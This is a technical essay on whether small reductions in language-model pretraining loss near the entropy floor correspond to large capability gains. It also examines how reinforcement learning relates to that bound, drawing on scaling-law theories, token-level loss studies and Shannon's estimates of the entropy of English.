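Gwern's main evidence that small drops matter was the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3. He wrote that GPT-3 had cut the loss roughly in half, from 3.3 to 1.73, and had gained the ability to learn new tasks from a few examples in its prompt. But the 3.3 is in bits and the 1.73 is in nats. GPT-2's loss was about 2.3 nats, so the drop was closer to a quarter. The correction strengthens his case, since the same gain in ability came with a smaller drop in loss.

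Gwern's comparison with people holds up less well. He puts human performance at about 0.7 bits per character and asks how anyone could deny that a model understands text if it predicts every string as well as a person does. But the small models that beat people at prediction in experiments by Shlegeris and colleagues understood far less of the text. This doesn't quite refute Gwern, because those models did better on average, while his condition was every string. A model can beat people overall by predicting names and stock phrases better, yet still do worse on text that takes thought to predict. An average loss below the human one therefore doesn't show that a model has learned the parts that take thought.

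### How an average hides a large change

Suppose that 1% of the tokens in a text depend on some ability, such as carrying out one step of a calculation, and that a model has a loss of 3 nats on each of them. If the model learns the ability and its loss on those tokens falls to 1 nat, with nothing else changed, the mean loss falls by 1% of 2 nats, or 0.02 nats. But the probability it gives each correct token rises from *e*⁻³, or about 5%, to *e*⁻¹, or about 37%. If a task requires five such tokens in a row, the chance of getting them all right rises from about 3 in 10 million to about 1 in 150.

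The same drop of 0.02 can come about in other ways:

| Where the loss falls | Chance of each affected token | Chance of five in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of tokens, from 3 nats to 1 | 5% to 37% | 3 in 10 million to 1 in 150 |
| Every token, by 0.02 nats (shown for a token at 3 nats) | 5.0% to 5.1% | 3.1 to 3.4 in 10 million |
| 20% of tokens, from 0.1 nats to 0 | 90% to 100% | 61% to 100% |

The mean loss alone does not distinguish the top row from the bottom row. In the bottom row, the affected tokens might be commas and line breaks, and a user would hardly notice the improvement. In the top row, the model goes from never completing a five-step calculation to completing it occasionally, and it could complete it regularly with several attempts and a way to check them. Success on longer tasks would rise by an even larger factor.

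The arithmetic shows that a tiny drop in loss can accompany a large gain in ability. Whether real drops look like the top row or the bottom one depends on what models learn late in training, which two theories address.

### Skills that become rarer

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) starts from the idea that knowledge comes in discrete pieces, called quanta. A quantum might be a fact, an algorithm such as addition, or the habit of continuing a numbered list. The theory rests on three assumptions. First, a network has either learned a given quantum or it hasn't. Second, networks learn quanta in order of usefulness, so scaling only adds more of them. Third, the frequencies at which quanta are needed to predict text follow a power law, as word frequencies do.

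Number the quanta from the most to the least frequently used. The *k*th is the relevant one for a share of tokens

$$p_k = \frac{k^{-(1+\alpha)}}{\zeta(1+\alpha)},$$

where the zeta function in the denominator only makes the shares add up to 1. In the simplest version, every token depends on one quantum, and learning that quantum lowers the loss on its tokens from *b* to *a*. A model that has learned the first *n* quanta then has a loss of *a* everywhere except on the tokens that need a later one:

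$$L_n = a + (b-a)\sum_{k>n} p_k \;\approx\; a + \frac{b-a}{\alpha\,\zeta(1+\alpha)}\,n^{-\alpha}$$

So the loss falls as a smooth power law toward the floor *a*, even though the model learns each quantum all at once. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, the number of quanta learned, *n*, is proportional to the model's parameter count *N*, and the reducible loss falls as *N* to the power −α. The model-size term in the Chinchilla formula has the same form, where α is 0.34.

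With that exponent, the theory gives a definite version of the last-bits argument. Take a model that has learned 1,000 quanta and call its reducible loss 100%:

| Quanta learned | Reducible loss left | New quanta per percentage point removed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100% | |
| 10,000 | 46% | 170 |
| 100,000 | 21% | 3,600 |
| 1,000,000 | 10% | 79,000 |

Reducing loss by a given amount near the floor requires learning hundreds of times as many quanta as the same reduction at higher loss. If ability means the number of different things a model knows or can do, nearly all of it is gained in the last fraction of the loss. But these late quanta are also the ones least often needed to predict text, and the theory doesn't specify whether they are useful skills, such as proof techniques, or obscure facts.

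Rare quanta also take a lot of text to learn. If a network has to see a quantum used some minimum number of times to learn it, then with this exponent, learning ten times as many quanta requires about 22 times as much text. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) extends this point to repeated text, which adds no new rare skills, so the benefit of a larger model depends on how much distinct text is available. A developer who has used up the available text could therefore miss the last quanta however large the model is.

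Michaud and colleagues first tested the theory on an artificial problem. They trained small networks on strings of bits, and part of each string identified one of 500 subtasks. Each subtask was to say whether a particular set of three bits, out of 100, contained an odd number of ones. Some subtasks came up much more often than others, following a power law. The networks learned each subtask abruptly, roughly in order of frequency, while the average loss fell smoothly. This shows that the mechanism can work on data designed to fit it.

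The support is weaker for real language. "The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" took 10,000 tokens that a very small model predicted confidently and correctly, and grouped them by how the model's weights would have to change to predict each one better. Many groups looked like recognizable skills, such as continuing a sequence of numbers. Ranked by size, the groups shrank with an exponent of about −1.24. The paper predicted −1.08 and put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the two are compatible. However, it derived the prediction from the exponent of the total loss, 0.083, whereas its formula concerns the reducible loss. The Chinchilla exponent of 0.34 would give −1.34, which the measurement also allows. The choice of exponent matters because halving the reducible loss takes about 8 times as many quanta with 0.34 and more than 4,000 times as many with 0.083.

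The theory also predicts that loss falls more slowly with data than with parameters, which may be false. For a parameter exponent of 0.34, the data exponent should be 0.25. This is close to the 0.28 that Hoffmann and colleagues reported, but the later reanalysis of their results found that loss falls slightly faster with data than with parameters. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) also reports that the theory usually underestimates how fast loss falls with training steps. The paper proposes an alternative in which finishing one skill triggers the learning of the next, and in which the exponents for parameters and steps are equal. This alternative keeps the discrete skills and the power law, so the late skills are still numerous and rare.

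Michaud and colleagues consider discreteness their riskiest assumption. When they followed individual tokens across models of different sizes, the loss on some tokens fell suddenly at one size, but the loss on most improved at several sizes. They suggest that these tokens depend on many quanta, but say a smooth process without quanta might be a simpler explanation.

### How halving the loss could double the combinations

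The quantization model treats skills as separate, but hard problems usually require several at once. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023) analyzes how a drop in loss affects a model's ability to combine skills.

Increasing the training data from 100 billion to a trillion tokens changes a model's behavior a lot but its loss very little. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the Chinchilla formula predicts that the loss falls from 2.12 to 1.95, or 8%. One proposed explanation is that a model's mistakes show up only in the reducible loss (the part above the entropy floor), which falls by 38%.

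One example is a sentence by the computer scientist Terry Winograd: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Human readers know at once that "they" refers to the councilmen. A model that can't tell, and gives each reading a probability of one half, has a loss of ln 2 (0.69 nats) when asked who feared violence, and all of that loss is reducible. Ambiguous pronouns are common, so a model that can't resolve them should have a higher loss in many places.

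The theory formalizes this with three assumptions. Each passage of text comes from a random draw of *k* skills, all of which are needed to understand it. Multiple-choice questions test whether a model has understood the passage. The average loss on those questions is within a factor of about 1.1 of the reducible loss on ordinary text. The theory defines competence at a skill as one minus the model's error rate on passages that need it.

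Suppose a model makes errors on a share θ of the passages. It would be natural to conclude that its error rate on each skill is also about θ. That doesn't follow, because the errors could all fall on passages that need the same few skills. Arora and Goyal get around this by counting. They show that at least a share 1 − α of the skills have an error rate of at most βθ whenever

$$H(\theta) < k\theta\left[\alpha\beta\ln\beta + (1-\alpha\beta)\ln\frac{1-\alpha\beta}{1-\alpha}\right]$$

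*H*(θ) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability θ. The left side measures how many ways the passages with errors can be chosen. The right side measures how unlikely a given choice is to put too many errors on a share α of the skills, when skills are drawn at random for each passage. If the right side is larger, no choice of passages can put that many errors on that share of the skills.

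For example, if each passage uses 8 skills and the model fails on 10% of passages, the inequality guarantees that at least 80% of skills have an error rate of 31% or less. If the reducible loss halves and the model fails on only 5% of passages, the bound on the error rate falls to 17%.

The result for combinations of skills comes from joining passages in pairs. After the reducible loss halves, about 10% of the pairs contain an error, the same share as for single passages before. Each pair of passages uses 16 skills, which can be grouped into 8 pairs of skills. The same inequality then applies to pairs of skills with the same numbers, so at least 80% of them have an error rate of 31% or less. Halving the loss again extends the guarantee to groups of four skills. By this reckoning, scaling a model's parameters and data tenfold, which roughly halves its reducible loss, makes it as good at pairs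 of skills as it was at single ones.

A set of 10,000 skills contains 50 million pairs and about 400 trillion groups of four, more than any training set could cover. A model that is competent at even a tenth of those groups of four must therefore be combining skills in ways that do not appear in its training set. Arora and Goyal use this to argue against the view that language models only repeat their training data.

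The mathematics is sound, but the conclusion depends on the assumption that links the loss to the questions, which is in effect that reducible loss consists of misunderstanding. If much of it consists of misjudging how often people write "however" instead of "but", a model could halve its reducible loss without understanding any passage better. Arora and Goyal prove that some set of questions always tracks the loss, but the questions they construct, which they call fairly artificial, test only whether the next word is on list A or list B. The theory also can't predict how fast the loss falls in a particular field, such as mathematics, when the overall loss falls. It shows how a small drop in loss would produce a large gain in ability if the drop came from better understanding.

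### Image models close to their fitted constant

Henighan and colleagues ran the most direct experiment on models near a floor, though with images rather than text. They trained networks to predict about 100 million web images, shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, one color value at a time. The curve they fitted levels off at 2.20 nats per value. On that curve, a model with 10 million parameters has a loss of 2.41 and one with 400 million has 2.33, so a 40-fold increase in size lowers the loss by only 3%.

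Henighan and colleagues next turned the networks into classifiers by replacing the output layer and training the whole network further to name the objects in ImageNet, a collection of labeled pictures. The classification error kept falling as a power law in model size, with no sign of flattening where the prediction loss did. Networks of the same sizes without the earlier training began to overfit, meaning they memorized the labeled pictures instead of learning to recognize new ones, so the extra size alone doesn't explain the gain. They concluded that a great deal of important information about meaning lies in the "last few bits".

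The largest of these models was still about 400 nats per picture above the floor. A picture consists of 3,072 color values, so the drop from 2.41 to 2.33 nats per value comes to about 250 nats per picture. Naming one of a thousand kinds of object takes at most 6.9 nats, so that drop could include everything that helped with classification and still leave plenty of room for texture and noise. At 8 by 8 pixels, billion-parameter models came within a few nats per picture of the fitted constant, but Henighan and colleagues ran the classification test only at the larger size.

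The experiment also doesn't show that the last bits caused the improvement. Henighan and colleagues mention that pretraining may instead help mainly by protecting large networks from overfitting later on. But the result does show, at least for these models, that performance can keep improving after the loss curve flattens.

As models grew, the loss on nearly all of a thousand test images, easy and hard alike, fell along the same kind of curve as the average, so the gains did not come from a few unusual pictures. Busy, colorful scenes with people improved most, and black-and-white pictures and those with plain backgrounds improved least. A brief check of text passages found the same regularity. Whatever larger models learn late therefore helps a little in almost every passage, though the gains within a passage are very uneven.

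### Which tokens hold the remaining loss

Michaud and colleagues measured the loss on each of about 10 million tokens for the Pythia models, an open family ranging from 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters. Losses close to zero were by far the most common, and larger models had more of them, but these tokens contribute almost nothing to the mean. Most of the mean comes from tokens the model predicted badly, with losses of 5 to 10 bits, which correspond to probabilities between 1 in 32 and about 1 in 1,000. Some of these predictions were bad because the model lacked knowledge, and others because nobody could have known what came next.

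Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024), in *Rho-1*, followed tokens over time. They took TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, and trained it on another 15 billion tokens of mathematical web pages. After every billion tokens they measured its loss on about 320,000 held-out tokens, and sorted these by whether the loss had changed by more than 0.2 nats:

| What happened to the loss | Share of tokens |
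|---|---|
| Stayed low | 51% |
| Fell | 26% |
| Rose | 12% |
| Stayed high | 11% |

So the improvement came from about a quarter of the tokens. Lin and colleagues also looked at tokens whose loss kept fluctuating. Most came from messy material such as timetables, reference lists, made-up symbols and gibberish. In ordinary sentences, they were often conjunctions, word endings and punctuation.

They then changed the training loss to count only 60% of the tokens. To choose these, they trained a second model on half a billion tokens of high-quality mathematical text and picked the tokens on which TinyLlama's loss exceeded the second model's by the most. Average accuracy on nine tests, mostly mathematical, was 38.1%, compared with 21.6% after ordinary training, although the loss on the excluded tokens rose considerably. This is good evidence that the mean loss mixes tokens that matter for a task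 with tokens that don't, and that a model can improve at the task while its loss on the other tokens rises.

The experiment by Lin and colleagues is weaker evidence about noise. The second model, which scored the tokens, was trained partly on synthetic mathematics problems, so its scores favored text resembling the tests. When they instead trained it on the same web pages as the main model, so it could only filter out hard-to-predict tokens, the best gain was 3.3 percentage points on six of the tests. Most of the improvement therefore came from steering the main model toward mathematics. Lin and colleagues tried the method only on models of up to 7 billion parameters and suggest that very large models might not need it.

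Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, tried to separate ignorance from real unpredictability. They used a larger model's probabilities in place of the true ones, which are unknown. If a small model's prediction of the next token is uncertain and a large model's is nearly certain, the token was knowable. If both predictions are uncertain, the researchers treated the token as unknowable. They compared LLaMA models with 7 billion parameters to ones with 30 or 65 billion, on Wikipedia articles created after the models' training data ended.

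The two models' uncertainties were strongly correlated. The tokens that only the large model was sure of tended to be dates, people's names and technical terms. A simple classifier that read the small model's internal activity could distinguish these tokens from those that both models were unsure of. Given one of each, it ranked them correctly more than 90% of the time, and more than 80% of the time on other kinds of text, such as code. The small model's internal state evidently reflects whether its uncertainty comes from a missing fact or from text that could reasonably continue in several ways.

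Ahdritz and colleagues acknowledge a built-in limit of the method. A token that leaves both models uncertain might be easy for a better one, so their "unknowable" tokens include any that only future models will learn to predict. A hard inference that neither model can make falls in the same category as a coin toss. Encyclopedia articles also contain many names and dates and few long arguments.

*What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) divides the loss into three components by type of error instead of type of token. The main one, error-entropy, depends on how high the model ranks the correct next token. The other two measure how well the model's probabilities match its ranking and how confident it is overall. Only error-entropy falls clearly and regularly as models grow. Of the others, one tends to rise slightly and one follows no consistent pattern. Larger models therefore improve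 mainly by ranking the correct token higher, and hardly at all by adjusting their confidence. That fits the idea that they are acquiring knowledge or skill, but it doesn't separate the two, since a model's ranking can improve on a footballer's birthday as well as on the next step of a proof.

### Reasoning, trivia and noise

The main objection to the last-bits argument is that the final fractions of loss may mostly reflect trivia. Gwern himself worried that a model might absorb "more and more literal data and facts" without learning to reason, or that the signal from reasoning might be so faint that learning to reason from it would take more text than exists. The token studies partly support the objection. The knowable tokens that Ahdritz and colleagues identified were largely facts, and many of the unstable tokens in the Rho-1 experiment were close to noise.

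None of these studies measures how much of a leading model's remaining reducible loss comes from reasoning. A rough calculation suggests that the share could be very small. Suppose that one token in a thousand depends on a difficult inference, and that perfect reasoning would reduce the loss on each of those tokens by 1 nat. The average loss would then fall by 0.001 nats per token. Under the Chinchilla formula, a model with 700 billion parameters and 14 trillion training tokens has a reducible loss of about 0.12 nats per token, so reasoning would account for less than 1% of it.

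Even if the objection is correct that most of the remaining loss is trivia, the last-bits argument could still be correct about ability. Trivia could account for 99% of what remains while the other 1% determines whether a model can do original mathematics. Pretraining loss counts a nat saved on a bibliography the same as a nat saved on a proof, so a further drop of 0.02 nats might come entirely from better reasoning or not from it at all. The order in which models learn matters more here than how the remaining loss divides between trivia and reasoning, and the evidence on that order is mostly from small models. Rare knowledge also contributes to ability, since a doctor or a programmer relies on thousands of facts that rarely appear in ordinary text.

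Another objection accepts that the last bits of loss reflect the deepest abilities but holds that they may be out of reach. The forum essay *larger language models may disappoint you* considers the possibility that most of the abilities people care about lie in a final sliver of loss just above the entropy of text. That sliver might be so thin that reaching it would take an infeasible amount of computation and no ordinary test set could detect it. In the detective novel example, solving the mystery saves only 0.00002 nats per token. If two models' losses typically differ by half a nat on any given token for unrelated reasons, detecting a difference that small with reasonable confidence would take more than 2 billion tokens of test text.

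If the last fractions of loss carry most of the ability, a flattening loss curve does not imply a capability ceiling, but the remaining ability may be too expensive to reach. Supporters of this argument reply that affordable drops in loss have already made models much more capable, as the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 did. This shows that not all of the useful reduction in loss was out of reach, but it leaves open how much of the rest developers can afford.

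## The case that reinforcement learning removes the pretraining bound

The difficulty of removing the last fractions of loss matters less if a model can gain ability without predicting text any better. People who think reinforcement learning removes the pretraining bound argue that the entropy floor limits only how well a model can predict given text, while reinforcement learning trains a model to succeed at a task, where no such floor applies. They can point to OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025, which Mowshowitz attributes almost entirely to reasoning and other training after pretraining.

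### Predicting an answer and getting it right

Write *x* for a question and *y* for a complete answer. Let *p* be the probabilities with which people write each answer, π the model's probabilities, and *r* the reward that a checker gives. The two objectives are then

$$\text{pretraining: minimize}\quad \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\big[-\ln \pi(y\mid x)\big]\;\ge\; H(p)$$

$$\text{reinforcement learning: maximize}\quad \mathbb{E}_{y\sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;\le\; \max_y\, r(x,y)$$

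In pretraining, the model learns to match how often people give each answer. Reinforcement learning instead scores answers the model generates, and the human probabilities *p* do not appear in the objective. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the highest possible average reward is 1, however unpredictable human answers are.

Suppose a question has two plausible answers and 30% of people write the right one:

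| Model's probability for the right answer | Loss on people's answers, in nats | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.61 | 30% |
| 50% | 0.69 | 50% |
| 90% | 1.64 | 90% |
| 99% | 3.23 | 99% |

The perfect predictor, in the top row, is at the entropy floor and fails 70% of the time. Any gain in success raises its loss. The entropy of a given text is fixed. Success also has a limit, at 100%, but a developer can replace a solved task with a harder one.

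Something similar happened to a real model with 1.5 billion parameters, which Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) compared before and after a long run of reinforcement learning in *The Invisible Leash?*. Its average accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics contest for American high school students, rose from 31% to 46%. Wu and colleagues also measured how well the model predicted reasoning written by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. On contest problems that the model solved neither before nor after the training, its perplexity on that reasoning rose from 8.8 to 14.9, an increase in loss of about half a nat per token. But perplexity fell on a group of olympiad problems that the model had newly learned to solve.

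AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, is usually cited as proof that a system can surpass human ability in this way. It learned chess, shogi and Go from the rules alone, without human games, so it had no human distribution to imitate. It started with random moves, played millions of games against itself, and trained its network to predict the moves that its search found best and the winner of each game. It then beat the strongest chess program of the time. By contrast, the small chess models that Zhang and colleagues trained on human games reached a rating of only about 1500.

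AlphaZero differs from a language model in several relevant ways. Every game ends in a result that the rules determine, so even two random players produce wins and losses to learn from. A network that writes random tokens will practically never produce a correct proof, which is why developers begin with pretraining. Games also have a perfect simulator and a short list of legal moves. The resulting skill is narrow, too. Toby Ord recalls in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) that one DeepMind agent played Go better than any human but could not play even tic-tac-toe. Training an agent on one Atari game usually made it harder for that agent to learn another.

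### Why better reasoning can leave the loss unchanged

A model's reasoning can improve a great deal without any change in its measured loss, because loss is measured on a fixed passage rather than on the text the model writes when it reasons. In a loss test, the model must produce its probabilities for each token in a single pass through the network, without writing notes first.

Suppose a model that writes no intermediate steps gives 888 a probability of 10% in the passage "37 × 24 = 888". Its loss on 888 is then 2.3 nats. Reinforcement learning might teach it to write that 37 × 20 is 740, that 37 × 4 is 148, and that the sum is 888, and so get the answer right 99% of the time. The passage contains none of these steps, so the model's loss on 888 there can stay at 2.3 nats.

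In symbols, let *q* be the question, *a* the right answer and *z* a chain of thought. The loss test and ordinary use depend on different probabilities:

$$\text{loss test: } \pi(a\mid q) \qquad\qquad \text{ordinary use: } \sum_z \pi(z\mid q)\,\pi(a\mid q,z)$$

Training can raise the sum on the right by making useful chains of thought more likely, without changing the probability on the left. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), a short summary of Pachocki's article, he acknowledges that chain-of-thought reasoning does not reduce a model's perplexity, the measure he proposes. Letting the model reason before every token of the test would make some tokens more predictable, but that would be a different measurement and require far more computation.

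### How the base model limits what training can reach

Pachocki nevertheless thinks the techniques developers use on top of pretraining mostly harness the intelligence pretraining produced. A well-known derivation makes this idea precise by showing reinforcement learning as only redistributing probability among answers the base model could already give.

Many training methods reward success but charge the model for moving away from the base model. If π₀ stands for the base model's probabilities, the objective is

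$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),$$

where β is the price, in units of reward, of each nat of divergence. The derivation, as Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, presents it, starts from the base model's probabilities reweighted by the reward:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

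Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives *r*(*y*) = β ln(π\*(*y*)/π₀(*y*)) + β ln *Z*. Substituting this into the objective cancels the base model's probabilities:

$$J(\pi) = \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\ln\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_0(y)} - \ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right] + \beta\ln Z = \beta\ln Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The objective has exactly one maximum, at π = π\*, because *Z* does not depend on π and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only there. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) describes this as a Bayesian update, with the base model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

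With a pass-or-fail reward, every right answer gains the same factor, e^(1/β), relative to every wrong one. The odds of success therefore grow by that factor. At β = 0.23 it is about 77:

| Base model's success rate | Best success rate after training |
|---|---|
| 50% | 99% |
| 10% | 90% |
| 1% | 44% |
| One in a million | About 1 in 13,000 |
| 0 | 0 |

If the base model solves a problem by one method 8% of the time and by another 2% of the time, the first method remains four times as common after training. A method with zero probability stays at zero whatever its reward, because training multiplies the existing probability.

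Developers can lower β or drop the penalty, and Dymetman notes that some recent work recommends dropping it. At β = 0, any model that always answers correctly is optimal, whether or not the base model could have found those answers. But the training program still has to find them, and its usual method, the policy gradient, learns only from the model's own attempts:

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(y)\,\nabla\ln\pi(y)\big]$$

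Reinforcement learning changes the weights to make each attempt more likely in proportion to its reward. An answer the model never produces contributes nothing to the update. If every attempt fails, the gradient estimate is zero and the weights don't change. *LoRA Without Regret* (John Schulman and colleagues at Thinking Machines, 2025) makes the same point about a model that starts out earning no reward.

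Training may even make a model lose right answers that the base model had. Reweighting keeps all of them in proportion, but a real network may be unable to represent the reweighted probabilities exactly, and it can much more easily learn to repeat one right answer. Dymetman gives an example with three right answers and two wrong ones. One model is right 93% of the time and keeps the three right answers in proportion. The other is right 98% of the time but gives the same answer in 88% of its attempts. Once β is below about 0.06, the repetitive model scores better on the objective. This could explain experiments in which a base model, given enough attempts, solves problems that the trained model misses.

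### What a one-in-a-million success costs

The zero in the bottom row of the table almost never occurs in practice. A language model computes its probabilities with the softmax function, which gives every token in the vocabulary a probability above zero. Wu and colleagues point out that every finite answer therefore has a nonzero probability, unless the developer's sampling settings exclude unlikely tokens. The practical limit is how much sampling it takes to find a rare answer.

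If a model succeeds with probability *s*, the chance of at least one success in *n* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ. For a success rate of one in a million:

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 16 | 0.0016% |
| 8,192 | 0.8% |
| 1 million | 63% |
| 3 million | 95% |

At 10,000 tokens per attempt, 3 million attempts come to 30 billion tokens for a single problem. By Thinking Machines' count, DeepSeek made about 5.3 million attempts over the whole training of its reasoning model R1-Zero. It made 16 attempts each time it drew a question. If each attempt had a one-in-a-million chance of success, all 16 would almost certainly fail.

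Tests can't easily distinguish a rare success from an impossible one. Wu and colleagues calculate that after 8,192 failures in a row, one can be 95% confident only that the success rate is below about 1 in 2,700. But an answer with a probability above zero may still be too unlikely to appear in practice. If an answer requires 20 unlikely choices and the model makes each with a probability of 1%, the whole answer has a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰, and no computer will ever sample it.

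A curriculum of easier problems can change these numbers completely. Suppose the success rate is one in a million because the problem takes six steps and the model gets each one right 10% of the time. On an exercise that requires only one of the steps, 16 attempts have an 81% chance of producing a success, so training can begin. As the model gets better at the steps, the full problem comes within reach:

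| Success on each step | Success on all six | Average attempts per success |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0001% | 1,000,000 |
| 30% | 0.07% | 1,400 |
| 50% | 1.6% | 64 |
| 70% | 12% | 9 |
| 90% | 53% | 2 |

If the six steps are different skills and each takes 1,000 attempts to learn, the exercises take 6,000 attempts, compared with a million for one lucky success on the full problem. Self-play automatically gave AlphaZero this kind of curriculum, because its opponent was always about as strong as it was.

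The KL penalty need not prevent such a climb. Wu and colleagues studied a 1.5-billion-parameter model whose training method periodically resets the reference point, so the penalty measures distance from the latest model instead of the original one. Each reset lets the odds of success grow by the same factor again. At a factor of 77, a one-in-a-million success rate could reach 32% after three rounds and 97% after four, provided that training finds some successes to reinforce in each round.

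The arithmetic assumes that the hard problem breaks into steps, easier problems exercise the same steps, and what the model learns on them carries over. A proof that depends on one unusual idea may have no easier version. In that case, the model needs a base success rate high enough to sample the idea, and the support argument still mostly applies.

A better base model raises that rate. In the earlier example of an ability that affects 1% of tokens, reducing average loss by 0.02 nats would let a reinforcement learning run find its first success on a five-step task after about 150 attempts instead of more than 3 million. So even if reinforcement learning has no floor of its own, the last small reductions in pretraining loss can determine whether it starts learning on a hard problem.

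### One bit per attempt

Ord's 2025 essay raises a different difficulty, which is that each attempt teaches the model so little. A token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 carries at most about 16 bits of information. During most of pretraining, Ord estimates, it carries about 3 bits that the model could not already predict. The result of a pass-or-fail attempt with success rate *s* carries

$$h(s) = -s\log_2 s - (1-s)\log_2(1-s)$$

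bits. This is 1 bit when the model succeeds half the time, 0.47 bits at a success rate of 10%, and only 0.00002 bits at one in a million, because another failure is hardly news.

The longer the chain of thought, the less of that one bit a model gets per token. An attempt of more than 10,000 tokens, which Ord considers typical of early reasoning models, provides less than 0.0001 bits per token, and an agentic task that takes a million tokens provides less than a millionth of a bit per token. Pretraining, at his figure of 3 bits per token, provides at least 30,000 times as much information per token as the first and at least 3 million times as much as the second.

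The comparison overstates pretraining's advantage when loss is near its floor. Most of the 3 bits are then entropy, from which a model can learn nothing that helps with other text. The 700-billion-parameter model in the Chinchilla table has only 0.12 nats (less than 0.2 bits) of reducible loss per token. That is still well over a thousand times what a 10,000-token attempt provides per token.

Thinking Machines argues that the limit holds because a policy-gradient update is a direction multiplied by a number. The direction depends only on the tokens of the attempt, which the model wrote itself. Any information in the update about what the checker rewards must therefore come from the number, which has only two possible values when the result is pass or fail.

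If this bound is right, reinforcement learning should need very few parameters to store what it learns. Thinking Machines tested this by training Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts each, which provide at most 320,000 bits. It froze the original weights and trained only a small set of added ones, a method called LoRA. With about 3 million added parameters, the model reached the same accuracy as when all 8 billion were trained. In supervised training on large sets of example answers, by contrast, the smallest sets of added weights ran out of capacity and fell behind.

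In *TinyLoRA*, researchers at Meta went much further and trained only 13 parameters of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with reinforcement learning. The model reached 91% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. This is weaker evidence of learning from scratch than the small number of trained parameters might imply. Thinking Machines avoided Qwen models in its main tests because their pretraining data had already improved their mathematics, which makes it hard to tell what reinforcement learning adds.

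Few bits can be enough when training only has to select a behavior. Picking one possibility out of a million takes about 20 bits. The derivation with the KL penalty gives the same figure. Dymetman shows that moving from a success rate of *s* to certain success requires a divergence of at least −ln *s* from the base model. For one in a million, that is 13.8 nats, or 20 bits. Over an answer of 1,000 tokens, this averages 0.014 nats per token, so a model that nearly always succeeds can differ very little per token, on average, from one that nearly always fails. A habit such as checking each step also helps on thousands of problems, and the model has to learn it only once.

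Reinforcement learning would be an impractical way to learn unfamiliar facts. A model that has to guess a six-digit number absent from its training data needs about a million attempts, while a single sentence of pretraining text could state it. The small number of bits that reward provides therefore fits the theory that reinforcement learning mainly selects among things pretraining already taught, but doesn't prove it. The bound concerns how much the training reveals about what earns reward, and a system can work out a great deal from a little information. AlphaZero, for example, developed superhuman play in Go from rules that fit on a page.

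AlphaZero got much more than one bit from each game, because at every position its network learned to match the move probabilities produced by its search. Thinking Machines acknowledges that the limit may apply only to policy-gradient methods and that a system that learns to predict its surroundings could gain more. Partial credit can also carry more than one bit, though Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from it. He adds that some bits are worth more than others, since whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always relevant to the task, while much of pretraining goes toward learning details such as the exact wording of a hasty forum comment.

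Reinforcement learning may also have steeply diminishing returns. *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (Ord) compares benchmark results for OpenAI's reasoning models and finds that a gain that takes 100 times as much computation when the model is answering typically takes 10,000 times as much in reinforcement learning. Developers could manage the early increases in reinforcement learning computation because they started from a very small base.

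Ord suggests that reinforcement learning produces depth without breadth, which would reconcile its low information rate with the success of reasoning models. Pretraining covers thousands of subjects that no developer had in mind, and his examples include fashion advice and Ming dynasty politics. Reinforcement learning covers what developers choose to train on, mainly mathematics and software, where a program can check the result. If he is right, models can far exceed the pretraining bound on those tasks, but their ability in most other subjects still depends on how well the base model learned to predict text.

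## Where the floor lies and how close models are to it

The entropy floor limits how much better a base model can get at predicting text. A model's measured loss gives only an upper bound on the floor. Researchers have used human readers, scaling laws and language models to estimate how far below that bound the floor might lie.

### Guessing and betting on letters

In 1951 Shannon asked a person to read part of a passage and keep guessing the next character, from the 26 letters and the space, until the guess was right. He recorded how many guesses each character took. An identical twin who made the same guesses could recover the text from these numbers. A code for the numbers is therefore also a code for the text, so the entropy of the numbers is an upper bound on the entropy of the text.

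Shannon also derived a lower bound. If a reader guesses in order of probability, the character in fourth place is no more likely than any of the three above it, so frequent fourth guesses are a sign of real uncertainty. Write *qᵢ* for the share of characters that take *i* guesses. The entropy *H*, in bits per character, then satisfies

$$\sum_i i\,(q_i-q_{i+1})\log_2 i \;\le\; H \;\le\; -\sum_i q_i\log_2 q_i$$

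If a reader guesses 80% of characters on the first try, 10% on the second, and 5% each on the third and fourth, Shannon's lower and upper bounds on the entropy are 0.50 and 1.02 bits per character. When his readers had seen the preceding 100 characters, the bounds were 0.6 and 1.3 bits. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (Zhong, Sivan and colleagues, 2026) summarizes his result as about 1 bit per character, or a redundancy of around 80% compared with the 4.8 bits that 27 equally likely characters would each carry.

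The lower bound assumes that the reader ranks the characters correctly. A reader who misses a pattern needs more guesses, which can push the calculated bound above the true entropy.

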